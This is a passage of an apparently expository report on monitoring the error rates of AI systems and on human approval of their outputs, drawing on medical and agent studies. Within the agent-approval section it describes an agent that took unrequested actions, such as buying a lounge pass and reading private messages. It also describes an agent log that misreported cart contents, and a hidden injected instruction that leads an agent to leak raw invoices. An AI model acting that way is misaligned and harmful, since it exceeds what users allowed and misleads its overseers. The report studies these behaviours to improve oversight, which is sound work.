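Suppose the second model disagrees with the X-ray reader on 2% of 10,000 unaudited reports. On 200 audited reports, it disagrees three times (1.5%), but radiologists find only two real misses (1%). The disagreement rate seems to overstate the miss rate by half a percentage point, so the estimated miss rate is 2% − 0.5% = 1.5%.

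The limit on false alarms holds even if the second model is poor, because the audited cases correct its bias. However, a poor model makes the estimate less precise, so the alarm may come later. Zhang and colleagues report that their monitoring was more accurate and timely than earlier methods in tests on image classification, language models and a telecommunications task. Their method reduces the need for audits but still requires some correct answers in every monitoring period.

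*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* uses estimates made without current answers for a different purpose, to decide which of several detected problems is most worth repairing. It warns that different sources of change can occur together, so an estimate based on only one of them may be inaccurate. Such estimates can help engineers decide where to look first, but they are weaker grounds for declaring a system fit to act.

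### From results to a state

The limits on false alarms in these tests mean that an alarm is strong evidence of trouble. The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence of safety, since the sample may be small, the results late or the rise in errors gradual. A "valid" state should therefore require positive evidence, such as a recent audit with an upper limit below the ceiling. The X-ray hospital could use these rules:

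| Finding | State | What makes it valid again |
|---|---|---|
| Complete audit within 30 days, limit below 1%, no alarm | Valid | Already valid |
| Audit overdue or results missing | In doubt | A complete audit that meets the standing rule |
| Inputs have changed, effect on errors unknown | In doubt | An audit of the new kind of film |
| Running score has reached 20 | Expired | Investigation, repair and renewed approval |
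| New version of the model | Expired for that version | Tests of the new version and its applicability score |

Missing information changes the state here even though nothing has visibly gone wrong. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend a similar rule for the parts of a robot or vehicle. A part should explicitly report an unknown or degraded status when observations are unavailable or its operating assumptions no longer hold, so that the rest of the system can respond.

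The aviation study indicates how much such a warning matters. Cima and colleagues class a failure of the camera system as minor if the system warns the pilots, but as hazardous, two levels higher, if it stops without a warning while another aircraft is approaching. For an aircraft without a pilot, they class the unannounced failure as catastrophic.

The 30-day limit is a judgement about how much harm could build up between audits. At 50,000 reports a year, the reader issues about 4,100 in 30 days. If its miss rate rose to 5% the day after an audit, it could produce about 205 misses before the state changed, compared with about 20 at the tolerated rate. A hospital that finds this unacceptable needs a shorter limit or a sequential audit between scheduled audits.

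Software can safely downgrade a state at once, because a mistake would result in extra work for radiologists. It can also lift an "in doubt" state caused only by an overdue audit, once a complete audit meets a rule that the hospital set beforehand. An "expired" state means that the evidence behind the original approval has failed, so whoever gave that approval should decide whether to restore it, rather than a department with a backlog or a vendor with a contract to protect.

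The same people should control the running score. Anyone who could restart it at 1 whenever it reached 15 could keep the alarm from sounding. Each restart also allows another 5% chance of a false alarm, so the hospital should log every restart with its reason and keep the earlier results.

A model update affects every part of the evidence. The new version may make different mistakes, and its internal features will have changed, so a cut-off set for the old version no longer has a known effect. Krumpl and colleagues' results suggest that the hospital may even need a different detector. Zheng and colleagues advise versioning a component's specification and updating it whenever the model, its training data or its domain changes. When a vendor runs the model remotely, this works only if the vendor announces every change.

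The hospital can reuse its evidence about the old version by running both versions on the same films while only the old one issues reports. Suppose the old version calls 5,000 films normal, with about 25 misses at its limit of 0.5%. The new version calls 5,100 films normal, including 150 that the old one deferred. Radiologists already read those 150, and they find two abnormal films. The old version also called the rest normal, so any misses there are among its 25. The new version therefore has at most about 27 misses in 5,100 reports, or 0.53%. This works only if the evidence for the old version is still valid, so a hospital can't get around an alarm by installing an update.

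## Experiments and interviews on explanations, confidence figures and reliance

When the X-ray reader's monitoring state is in doubt, a radiologist has to confirm each "normal" report, which protects patients only if the radiologist notices the wrong ones. Researchers have run many experiments to test whether people catch such errors, and whether an explanation or a confidence figure helps. In these experiments a person decides before any action is taken, so the results measure how well the human check works. A hospital can't use them to work out how often the X-ray reader would be wrong if nobody checked its reports.

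A person checking a system can accept a wrong output or reject a right one. An aid that only makes people agree more often leads them to reject fewer right outputs but accept more wrong ones. If the system is much more accurate than the people checking it, agreeing more often raises their accuracy even when they have learned nothing about when the system fails.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that in earlier studies crediting explanations with better decisions, the AI system alone was more accurate than people using its help. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the system's help, while the system alone was right 87% of the time. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has a related weakness. Its participants saw only correct advice,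 so the experiment couldn't test whether explanations also made people accept wrong advice.

### Confidence figures and explanations compared

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy asked 72 online workers to guess whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000. Participants saw eight facts about each person, made a guess, and then chose whether to keep it or use a model's answer. Their guesses were right 65% of the time, and the model was right 75% of the time on the same kind of cases.

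Half of the participants also saw the model's confidence, worded as how many times out of ten it is right about similar people. Participants who did not see this figure chose the model's answer about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. Those who saw it chose the model's answer much more often when its confidence was above 80%. The figure helped them judge when to rely on the model, but their final accuracy did not improve.

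This is probably because people and the model struggled with the same cases. Participants were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence, including the lowest. Passing a doubtful case to a person helps only if the person does better than the model on such cases. A radiologist may well do better than a network on difficult films, but the hospital should measure this before it sets a threshold for deferring cases.

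In a second experiment, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy replaced the confidence figure with a chart of feature attributions. The chart did not help people judge when to use the model's answer, and accuracy did not rise. However, the chart group and the two comparison groups had only nine people each, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect.

Bansal and colleagues ran a much larger test with 1,626 recruits. The tasks were to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, and to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers selected cases on which the model was about as accurate as people, 84% for the reviews and 65% for the logic questions. One group on each task saw the model's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short argument for the logic questions. Each group had about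 100 people.

On the beer reviews, people working alone scored 82%, and people who saw the model's answer and confidence scored 89%, which was also better than the model alone. Those who also saw an explanation of the model's answer scored 88%. In every task, adding an explanation of any form did not significantly improve people's scores over showing the answer and confidence alone, even when the researchers prepared the explanations by hand.

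These averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, the explanation instead improved accuracy by about 5% when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could already see those mistakes and had learned to rely on the model less.

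The same experiment offers incidental evidence about gating. The researchers used separate data to correct the model's poorly calibrated confidence scores, then split each set of 50 reviews at the median confidence. The less confident half contained seven of the model's eight mistakes. A system that acted alone on only the other half would have made one mistake in 25 actions, compared with eight in 50 if it had acted on every review. Twenty-five cases are far too few for a useful error bound, but here the confidence figure could have helped more if it had been used to choose which reviews a person should read than it did when displayed on the screen.

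### Clinicians and a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested explanations in conditions that should have favoured them, by deliberately building flawed models whose heat maps made the flaw visible. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the experiment, which the medical journal JAMA published in 2023. The 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who took part used real X-rays and clinical details to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's respiratory failure.

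The researchers randomly assigned about half of the clinicians to see heat maps with the models' predictions. Each clinician was to see three cases with an ordinary model and three with a biased one. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, and its heat maps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density. Clinicians' accuracy without any model was 73%, and it changed as follows:

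| Model | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 percentage points |
| Biased | −11.3 percentage points | −9.1 percentage points |

With the biased models, adding heat maps recovered about two of the 11.3 points that clinicians lost, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a real benefit, but even the top of that interval is well short of the full loss. MDedge, a medical news site, reports that most of the loss came from clinicians more often diagnosing conditions the patients didn't have. It also notes that the experiment was a web survey, and clinicians might behave differently on a ward.

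This experiment suggests that many clinicians would still rely on an AI's output even when its heat map is centred on the wrong part of an X-ray. A developer who compares hundreds of maps before approval is better placed to notice a pattern than a doctor with one patient and one map. This is another argument for using explanations in the assurance case rather than as a check on each output.

Heat maps also added little in a smaller experiment with 35 neurosurgeons, described in the systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* The surgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with a model's prediction, and finally with the prediction and a heat map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, then to 88.5% with the heat map, but the second increase was not statistically significant.

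Expertise may offer some protection against wrong AI assistance. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports a skin disease study in which non-experts trusted language models' explanations, right or wrong, and found vague ones more convincing. Wrong assistance did not mislead primary care providers. However, the biased models did mislead the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study. The two studies used different diseases and different kinds of error, so a hospital would need to test its own staff on the mistakes its system makes.

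### Explanations that language models write

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied how well readers can judge an answer from the text that accompanies it. Their 301 participants each read 40 answers from a language model and estimated the chance that each was right. The researchers also recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer, which participants did not see.

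The main measure was AUROC, which here shows how well right answers were separated from wrong ones, with 50% equivalent to guessing. Participants who read the models' usual explanations scored 59% to 60%, while the models' own probabilities scored 75% to 78%.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", a difference that could be chance.

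The certainty of the wording was more useful. People trusted "I am not sure" less than "I am somewhat sure", and trusted "I am sure" most. The researchers then kept only the ratings of explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, to simulate a system that always words its answers this way. Participants' estimates became more accurate, and they separated right answers from wrong ones better. But they did not answer a larger share of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Most did not know enough to replace an answer they rightly doubted. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

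The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now well behind the best systems, so these percentages may not apply to current models. The experiment still gives one reason to let software use a model's confidence directly. The probabilities predicted errors better than readers' impressions of the text did, though they would still need the usual check against calibration data.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which people relied too little on an AI system. Participants answered a question, saw the AI's prediction, and then saw an explanation. They were right 49.8% of the time after the prediction and 48.8% after the explanation, while their confidence rose. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they would probably have done much better by accepting every answer it gave. Participants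 who were more confident at the start were less likely to adopt a conflicting recommendation.

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found that participants with AI advice were slightly more confident than those without it, but found no evidence that explanations raised confidence further.

### Approving the actions of software agents

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching a website, editing a file or sending an email. Many agents ask a person to approve actions with serious consequences, and they show a record of what they have done so far.

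*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied such records with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology firm supervised the agent on everyday tasks. One participant, who ordered a pizza and extra items, read in the log that the agent had added three things to the cart and believed it, although the cart contained only two.

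The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements, marked each one as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked it to the relevant screenshots. Another 12 employees each checked eight finished tasks, half with the old display and half with the new one. Half of the results were wrong. Participants judged 35 of 48 results correctly with the old display and 37 of 48 with the new one. With the new display, they took 230 seconds on average to correctly identify a wrong result, compared with 271 with the old one. But they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong result, averaging 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one.

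With so few participants, these differences are uncertain. But the new display could plausibly create false confidence, because its marks came from the agent's own reasoning. If the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the participant saw a green tick. Across the studies, people who accepted wrong results often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tried to give people evidence that did not depend on the agent's account. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious instruction hidden in a document leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and file name look acceptable, so the reviewer can see the problem only by connecting the file to the invoices and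 to the user's original instruction.

Their system records each action and tracks which data went into each file. The researchers compared four approval screens with 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each screen. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe:

| Information on the screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
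| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's instruction and a log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated and linked to the evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

This is among the more favourable results for explanations, broadly defined. Hossain and colleagues cite earlier work, including a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and others, for the view that explanations can increase over-reliance unless they make an answer easier to check. Their last screen follows that principle, and people who used it approved fewer unsafe requests and took less time than people who used the log.

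The benefit of organising the evidence is uncertain, though. The adjusted difference between the last two screens was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with an interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, and the analysis was not preregistered. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. When violations depended on a chain of steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

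Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which is presumably far more than in ordinary use. If only ten requests in 1,000 were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the study, they would refuse about three more unsafe requests with the last screen than with the short description, but also about 58 more safe ones. People who almost never see an unsafe request might also become less careful.

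In a separate set of tests, the researchers let the monitoring software block actions by itself. This cut the share of cases in which one agent carried out an unsafe action from 43.3% to 5.0%. The result can't be compared directly with the 24.2% in the table because the tests were different, but it suggests that asking a person for permission may be the weaker safeguard when software already has the evidence needed to identify a violation.

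In a preregistered experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The experiment compared ways of granting permission and did not test explanations.

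One group approved or denied every action and blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user, and 53.9% of the unrequested actions were blocked. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and blocked 39.6%. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Only the difference between the first and third groups remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

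The second group's result is the most relevant to graded actions. The model referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, and users approved 46% of them. If the software had blocked every action the model referred, it would have stopped all seven, but also three of the 11 actions that the task required. Not all of Yan's seven actions were harmful. In the first group, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, perhaps because they wanted the agent to make it.

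"Ask" on the ladder of actions can therefore mean requesting a fact or requesting permission. The X-ray reader asks the radiographer for a missing fact, and the answer changes the applicability score. An agent that asks for permission hands the whole decision to someone who may have less information about the action than the software has. An organisation that counts such approval as a safeguard should first measure how many unsafe requests its own staff approve.

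### What users and specialists want

People often value explanations that do not improve their decisions. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, participants judged beer reviews and answered logic questions with an AI's help. On the beer reviews, 70% of those given the most elaborate hand-written explanations found the help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's answer and confidence. On the logic questions, the figures were 63% and 45%. The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on either task.

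Conversely, protection can get worse without lowering satisfaction. Yan's participants reported a high sense of control under all three permission designs, including the one that blocked the fewest unrequested actions. Such ratings can help a designer make a system acceptable to its users, but they are not evidence that it is safe.

Records of what happened are better evidence, and many organisations may not have them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, found that only 20% logged or audited the agents' actions. Without such records, a team can't calculate an error rate for the agent or for the people who approve its actions.

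*The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 15 specialists from Germany, Austria and Switzerland about what explanations could contribute to certification. The interviews took place between January and March 2024. The researchers approached people in their own professional networks whose projects or publications showed expertise in explainable AI or certification. A sample chosen this way can't show how common each opinion is in the profession.

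The interviewees found explanations most useful during development. They had used them to find errors and biases, check whether a model's behaviour was plausible, understand data better and help specialists in different departments communicate. One described a project where explanations exposed faults in an image model. Others described cases where explanations had failed, often because they were too complicated, the intended users had no time for them, or nobody knew enough about the subject to check the patterns the explanations revealed.

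The researchers summarized how much impact each interviewee expected explanations to have on certification: low for three, low to medium for three, medium for eight and medium to high for one. They conclude that the impact will be limited. This is fair if it means explanations won't be enough by themselves, but most interviewees still considered them a helpful addition to testing and other evidence.

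The interviewees' main doubt was whether anyone could show that an explanation was correct and sufficient. Almost all thought explainability could not be truly measured, or not without user studies. Different methods can explain the same decision differently, with no clear way to choose between them. Two interviewees pointed out that certifiers currently check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets a standard and assume that the evidence is accurate. But an explanation could be wrong even if the manufacturer were honest, and it is unclear who would be responsible for finding the error.

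The most optimistic interviewee cited the theoretical guarantees of methods such as Integrated Gradients, but Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem covers such methods and weakens that argument. Another interviewee raised a problem that affects testing too. Engineers who test conventional software often assume that if one input works, similar inputs will too, but this assumption is not justified for neural networks. A random audit of the films a hospital receives does not rely on that assumption.

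Several interviewees expected more from other kinds of evidence, including formal verification and measures of uncertainty. In *AI Certification*, Fresz, Brajovic and Huber combine these interviews with an earlier study of German industry and conclude that certifiers will rely mainly on examining how developers build their systems. The car, finance and food production companies in the earlier study asked for concrete tools and clear performance thresholds.

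## Deployed systems and prototypes that tie outputs to graded actions

The German companies that wanted clear performance thresholds would also have to decide what happens on each side of a threshold. A graded-action rule settles this in advance. The rule should depend on the evidence in the X-ray record, how easily someone could undo the action, and the harm it could do if it were wrong. It can then include another step, "act and notify", in which the system acts and immediately tells a person.

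### The rule table

The X-ray hospital might apply the same evidence to three different actions:

| Evidence | Move a film to the back of the queue | Report a routine film as normal | Report a film as normal for a smoker with a cough and weight loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in order | Act | Act | Act and notify |
| Score 0.74; projection missing | Act | Ask | Ask |
| Score 0.41; untested scanner | Defer | Defer | Defer |
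| Audit overdue | Act | Defer | Defer |
| Error bound just over 1% | Act | Fall back | Fall back |
| Audit found a run of misses | Stop | Stop | Stop |

Moving a film down the queue needs less evidence because a radiologist will still read it. For the smoker, "notify" means warning the family doctor that no radiologist has read the film and that a normal X-ray doesn't rule out cancer. If two rows apply, the software takes the more restrictive action, so a film with a missing detail goes straight to a radiologist when the audit is also overdue.

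Statistics alone can't supply the thresholds. Suppose that a radiologist's reading costs £10, that a missed finding does harm worth H, and that p is the chance of a miss. If the radiologist would have caught every miss, letting the network report alone is worthwhile only when

p × H < £10

A 1% ceiling is therefore justified only if a missed finding does no more than £1,000 of harm, the price of 100 readings. A hospital that values that harm at £50,000 needs a ceiling of 0.02%, and it would have to audit about 15,000 reports without a miss to show that the reader meets it. If radiologists would also have overlooked half of the findings the reader misses, the ceiling doubles to 0.04%.

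The table should also lower the permitted action when evidence is missing. Otherwise, if the server that collects audit results breaks down, software that takes the absence of reported misses as good performance will keep issuing reports. With the rule, the same breakdown sends films to radiologists, who will notice the extra work and ask why. The rule also prevents a vendor from keeping its permission by withholding a bad result. A test of any rule table is to delete one item from the record and check that this never raises the level of action permitted.

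Thresholds for stopping and restarting should differ, because audits are noisy. If a reader's true miss rate is 0.33%, an audit of 600 reports will find two or more misses about 59% of the time, which puts the limit above 1%. A hospital that falls back after every failed audit and restarts after every passed one will therefore stop or restart the reader at about half of its audits, even though the reader's performance hasn't changed.

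A thermostat avoids this problem by switching the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. The hospital can do something similar by requiring stronger evidence for a restart. That evidence is easy to collect after a fallback, because radiologists then read every film while the network runs in the background. At 137 "normal" results a day, the hospital would have 3,000 comparisons in about three weeks. Suppose it restarts the reader only if the limit is below 0.7%, which allows up to 13 misses. The reader with a 0.33% miss rate would pass about 86% of the time, and one with a 1% miss rate almost never would. The hospital should also count those 3,000 results in the next audit, because otherwise another two misses in 600 could immediately trigger another fallback.

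### A simple controller behind a complex one

An X-ray can wait for a radiologist, but a moving robot needs a controller at every moment. The Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, pairs a complex controller with a simple one. The complex one performs better, but nobody can prove it safe. Engineers can verify the simple one, which may do little more than brake.

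1. Engineers calculate the recoverable states, meaning the positions and speeds from which the simple controller can certainly keep the robot safe.
2. Several times a second, a small verified switch checks whether the robot would still be in a recoverable state at the next check if the complex controller stayed in charge.
3. If it would not, the simple controller takes over at once.

Suppose a warehouse robot has a top speed of 3 metres a second and needs 3 metres to stop. The switch checks every 0.2 seconds, and the robot can travel 0.6 metres between checks. The simple controller must therefore take over when a fixed obstacle is 3.6 metres away. To avoid rapid switching, the complex controller might get control back only when the way is clear for 5 metres.

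This guarantee holds however often the complex controller errs, so nobody has to run billions of trials to establish its error rate. It assumes that the brakes and distance sensor work and that the obstacle stays put. If a neural network has to recognise the obstacle, that network's error rate must be established instead. The design also needs a simple alternative that engineers can verify. Reading X-rays has no such alternative, because nobody can write down a provable rule for what a healthy lung looks like.

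### Diabetic eye screening

IDx-DR screens images for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness. In 2018 it became the first diagnostic AI that the US Food and Drug Administration authorised to work without a clinician interpreting the image. The manufacturer funded the supporting trial, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*).

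Staff with four hours' training photographed each patient's eyes. One algorithm checked whether the photographs showed the right area with adequate focus, colour and exposure. If a check failed, staff tried again. After three failed attempts, they widened the pupils with eye drops and tried up to three more times. About 24% of patients needed the drops. A second algorithm looked for disease only when the photographs passed. This is a working example of the "ask" action, in which the software requests better evidence before giving an answer.

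The system detected 173 of the 198 people who had more than mild disease, and gave a negative result to 556 of the 621 who did not. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%. It gave no result for 33 of 852 people (4%). Ten of those 33 had more than mild disease, so treating an ungradable photograph as a negative result would have cut sensitivity from 87% to 83%.

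Abràmoff and colleagues report that the system exceeded an endpoint of 85% for sensitivity. The estimate was above 85%, but its 95% interval, 81.8% to 91.2%, includes 85%, so the result is undecided under the interval-against-threshold rule. The trial did comfortably reject its formal hypothesis that sensitivity was below 75%. The system missed mostly milder cases, and it detected 37 of the 38 people whose disease threatened their sight.

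An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% in the laboratory, so a bound calculated there would have been badly wrong in the clinic. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute part of the drop to a stricter comparison, in which expert photographers covered more than twice as much of the retina, and part to photographs taken by newly trained staff.

IDx-DR thus has an error estimate with an uncertainty interval, a written operating domain (adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy), and a fixed rule for each output. Its image-quality check covers only part of what an applicability score should, because a sharp photograph can still show something outside the system's task. Six of 11 people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, got a negative result. The trial could not test monitoring over time because the developers had locked the software and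 enrolment lasted only seven months.

Explanation influenced the system's design but not the decision. The system has separate detectors for the bleeding and other damage that doctors recognise, and Abràmoff and colleagues argue that this lowers the risk of racial bias. The trial found no significant effect of race or ethnicity on sensitivity or specificity, which is better evidence than the argument alone.

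According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the manufacturer accepts contractual liability for the system's results and reports that more than 1,000 clinics have installed it. The liability arrangement is sensible because the company that vouches for the error rate also pays if it is wrong.

### Normal chest X-rays

ChestLink is a real counterpart to the invented X-ray reader. It received European certification in March 2022, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie. It signs off X-rays that it classifies as normal with high confidence. All others go to a radiologist with overlays and labels for up to 75 kinds of finding, according to Sectra's product page, *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*. The overlays therefore accompany only the X-rays that a person will read, and an automatic report doesn't require anyone to look at one.

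Oxipit, ChestLink's developer, begins each installation by analyzing the customer's past X-rays, which can provide evidence about the software's errors at that site. The trade site MedImaging reports that ChestLink processed more than 500,000 X-rays under supervision before certification and has an analytics page that updates in real time. That page serves as a monitoring state only if the software loses its permission to report when some reading on the page calls for it. The high-confidence cut-off is based on how normal the network rates the film, not on how well the film fits the operating domain.

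Published miss rates for this kind of software vary enormously. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* gives counts for 11 studies. The figures below follow from its counts for those by Vasilev, Subramanian, Blake and Plesner and their colleagues:

| Study | Films called normal | Share of those that were abnormal | Share of all abnormal films caught |
|---|---|---|---|
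| Vasilev, Russia | 315,491 | 0.09% | 99.9% |
| Subramanian, India | 1,010,825 | 0.10% | 66.7% |
| Blake, UK | 390 | 0.8% | 99.4% |
| Plesner, Denmark | 130 | 7.7% | 99.1% |

The software in India missed a third of the abnormal films, but only one in 1,000 of its "normal" results was wrong, because just 0.3% of the films were abnormal. ChestLink, the software in the Danish study, caught 99% of abnormal films, but 72% of the films came from patients with abnormalities, so one in 13 of its "normal" results was wrong.

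The Russian result also needs caution because the review counts no false alarms, which would mean that every film the software held back was abnormal. Those films made up 45% of a screening population, well above the review's usual range of 1% to 20%. The reviewers may have counted every film sent to a radiologist as abnormal. Vasilev is also the first author of the review, which concludes that such systems are ready for clinical use.

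*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for British hospitals. The researchers ran a different product for a year at five National Health Service sites without letting its results affect patients. The product classified 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays as normal, and about 6% of those classifications disagreed with the radiologists' reports. After removing 412 cases in which software had mislabelled a report, experts found 31 clinically significant misses.

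Storey and colleagues report a miss rate of 0.05%, which is 31 misses divided by all 63,083 X-rays. For an organisation that wants to issue the "normal" reports automatically, the relevant rate is 31 out of the 12,422 X-rays the software labelled normal, or 0.25%, with an upper limit of about 0.34% at 95% confidence. That would meet the invented hospital's 1% ceiling if the hospital accepts the experts' definition of a significant miss. The saving would be modest, because the software sent 80% of the X-rays to radiologists.

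These rates also need a human comparison. Gotkine (2024), in *AI Off-Label Tool Can Correctly Exclude Pathology in Chest Radiographs*, reports a later study by Plesner and colleagues of 1,961 adults at four Danish hospitals. The AI tool's rate of critical misses was equal to or lower than the radiologists'. RSNA, the North American radiology society whose journal published the study, quotes Plesner saying that more than 20% of all the X-rays could have been reported automatically. Plesner still wanted a live trial before widespread deployment.

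### One radiologist or two

In Sweden's MASAI trial, software gave each mammography examination a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined how many radiologists read it. Examinations that scored 10 got the usual two readings, and the rest got one, so a person still read every case. The radiologists saw the scores, and for examinations that scored 8 or more, they also saw marks on suspicious areas.

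*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to the usual two readings. Their main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one or within two years.

| Result | With AI | Two readings without AI |
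|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer interval cancers with AI support, 82 compared with 93. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the fall could be due to chance. The trial aimed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, which it narrowly did. AI support also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

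This is the strongest evidence for any medical system described here, because a randomised comparison measured what happened to patients. The trial tested the whole arrangement, though, so it can't separate the effect of the risk score from that of the marks on suspicious areas, which may have helped radiologists find cancers. If the marks did help, a kind of explanation improved the result, but the score alone decided how many radiologists read the images.

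The risk score estimates how likely cancer is, not whether the model is suited to the image, so an unfamiliar kind of image could in principle receive a low score. Keeping at least one radiologist on every case limits the harm from such an error.

### Cars and robots

A developer may approve a self-driving car only for certain streets, speeds and weather, called its operating domain, and the car has to respond when it is about to leave those conditions. Under the automation levels defined by the engineering body SAE International, a level 3 car may ask its driver to take over. A level 4 car must reach a "minimal risk condition", such as a stop at the roadside, without relying on a driver.

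Stopping has its own risks, so the car has to decide early. Braking gently from 30 metres a second, at 2 metres a second squared, takes 15 seconds and 225 metres. If the car recognises fog only after entering it, it will spend those 15 seconds in conditions it isn't approved for. Starting to slow down while visibility is still within the tested range is safer. Where the car stops also matters, since stopping in a live traffic lane may be more dangerous than driving slowly to the next exit.

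A self-driving car has an operating domain, continuous checks on its sensors and a graded set of actions. Evidence about its errors has to come from the developer's test and road data. The car's software can't wait for a person to read an explanation before it brakes, but an explanation may help investigators afterwards.

Temel (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, designed a system that records a robot's decisions. In one simulated case, a warehouse robot detects a worker 1.5 metres away and stops. The log links the decision to the sensor readings and records that the robot would have slowed down instead if the worker had been at least 2 metres away. Temel observes that Simplex and similar designs detect when a system violates a limit but don't explain why it approached that limit.

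The tests covered 500 simulated decisions, and Temel estimated the figures for competing methods without running them. The paper's headline result is that an investigator could reconstruct 98.1% of decisions, but it also counts 23 failures in 500, which makes the figure 95.4%. Both figures measure only whether the log contained an action, some alternatives and a reason, not whether the reason was faithful.

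### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI agent from Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against the company if it keeps to a contract with safety and privacy protections. According to TechTarget, the agent may renew only drugs that a licensed provider has already prescribed, and only for 30, 60 or 90 days. It checks for new warning signs and drug interactions, and Medical Economics (2026) reports that it defers to a clinician when uncertain.

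The pilot expands the agent's authority in stages. According to Healthesystems, a physician reviews each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review the decisions afterwards. Pharmacists can see which renewals came from the AI and may refer any of them to a physician, so the pilot will be a real example of "act and notify" once the agent acts alone.

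The state published results from the first five months in May 2026. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* gives the percentages, which work out roughly as follows for every 100 requests:

| AI's decision | Requests | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 72 | 66 | 6, because more information was necessary |
| Pass to a physician | 28 | 19 | 9, because the AI was too cautious |

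If the agent had acted alone, about one renewal in 11 would have gone out without information a physician wanted, such as a laboratory result. Many of those renewals might have been harmless, but a 9% disagreement rate is far above the error rates usually expected of an unsupervised system. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they worked from the information the AI had gathered, so they could have missed problems it never asked about. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the state has begun an independent review and that doctors were still checking every renewal.

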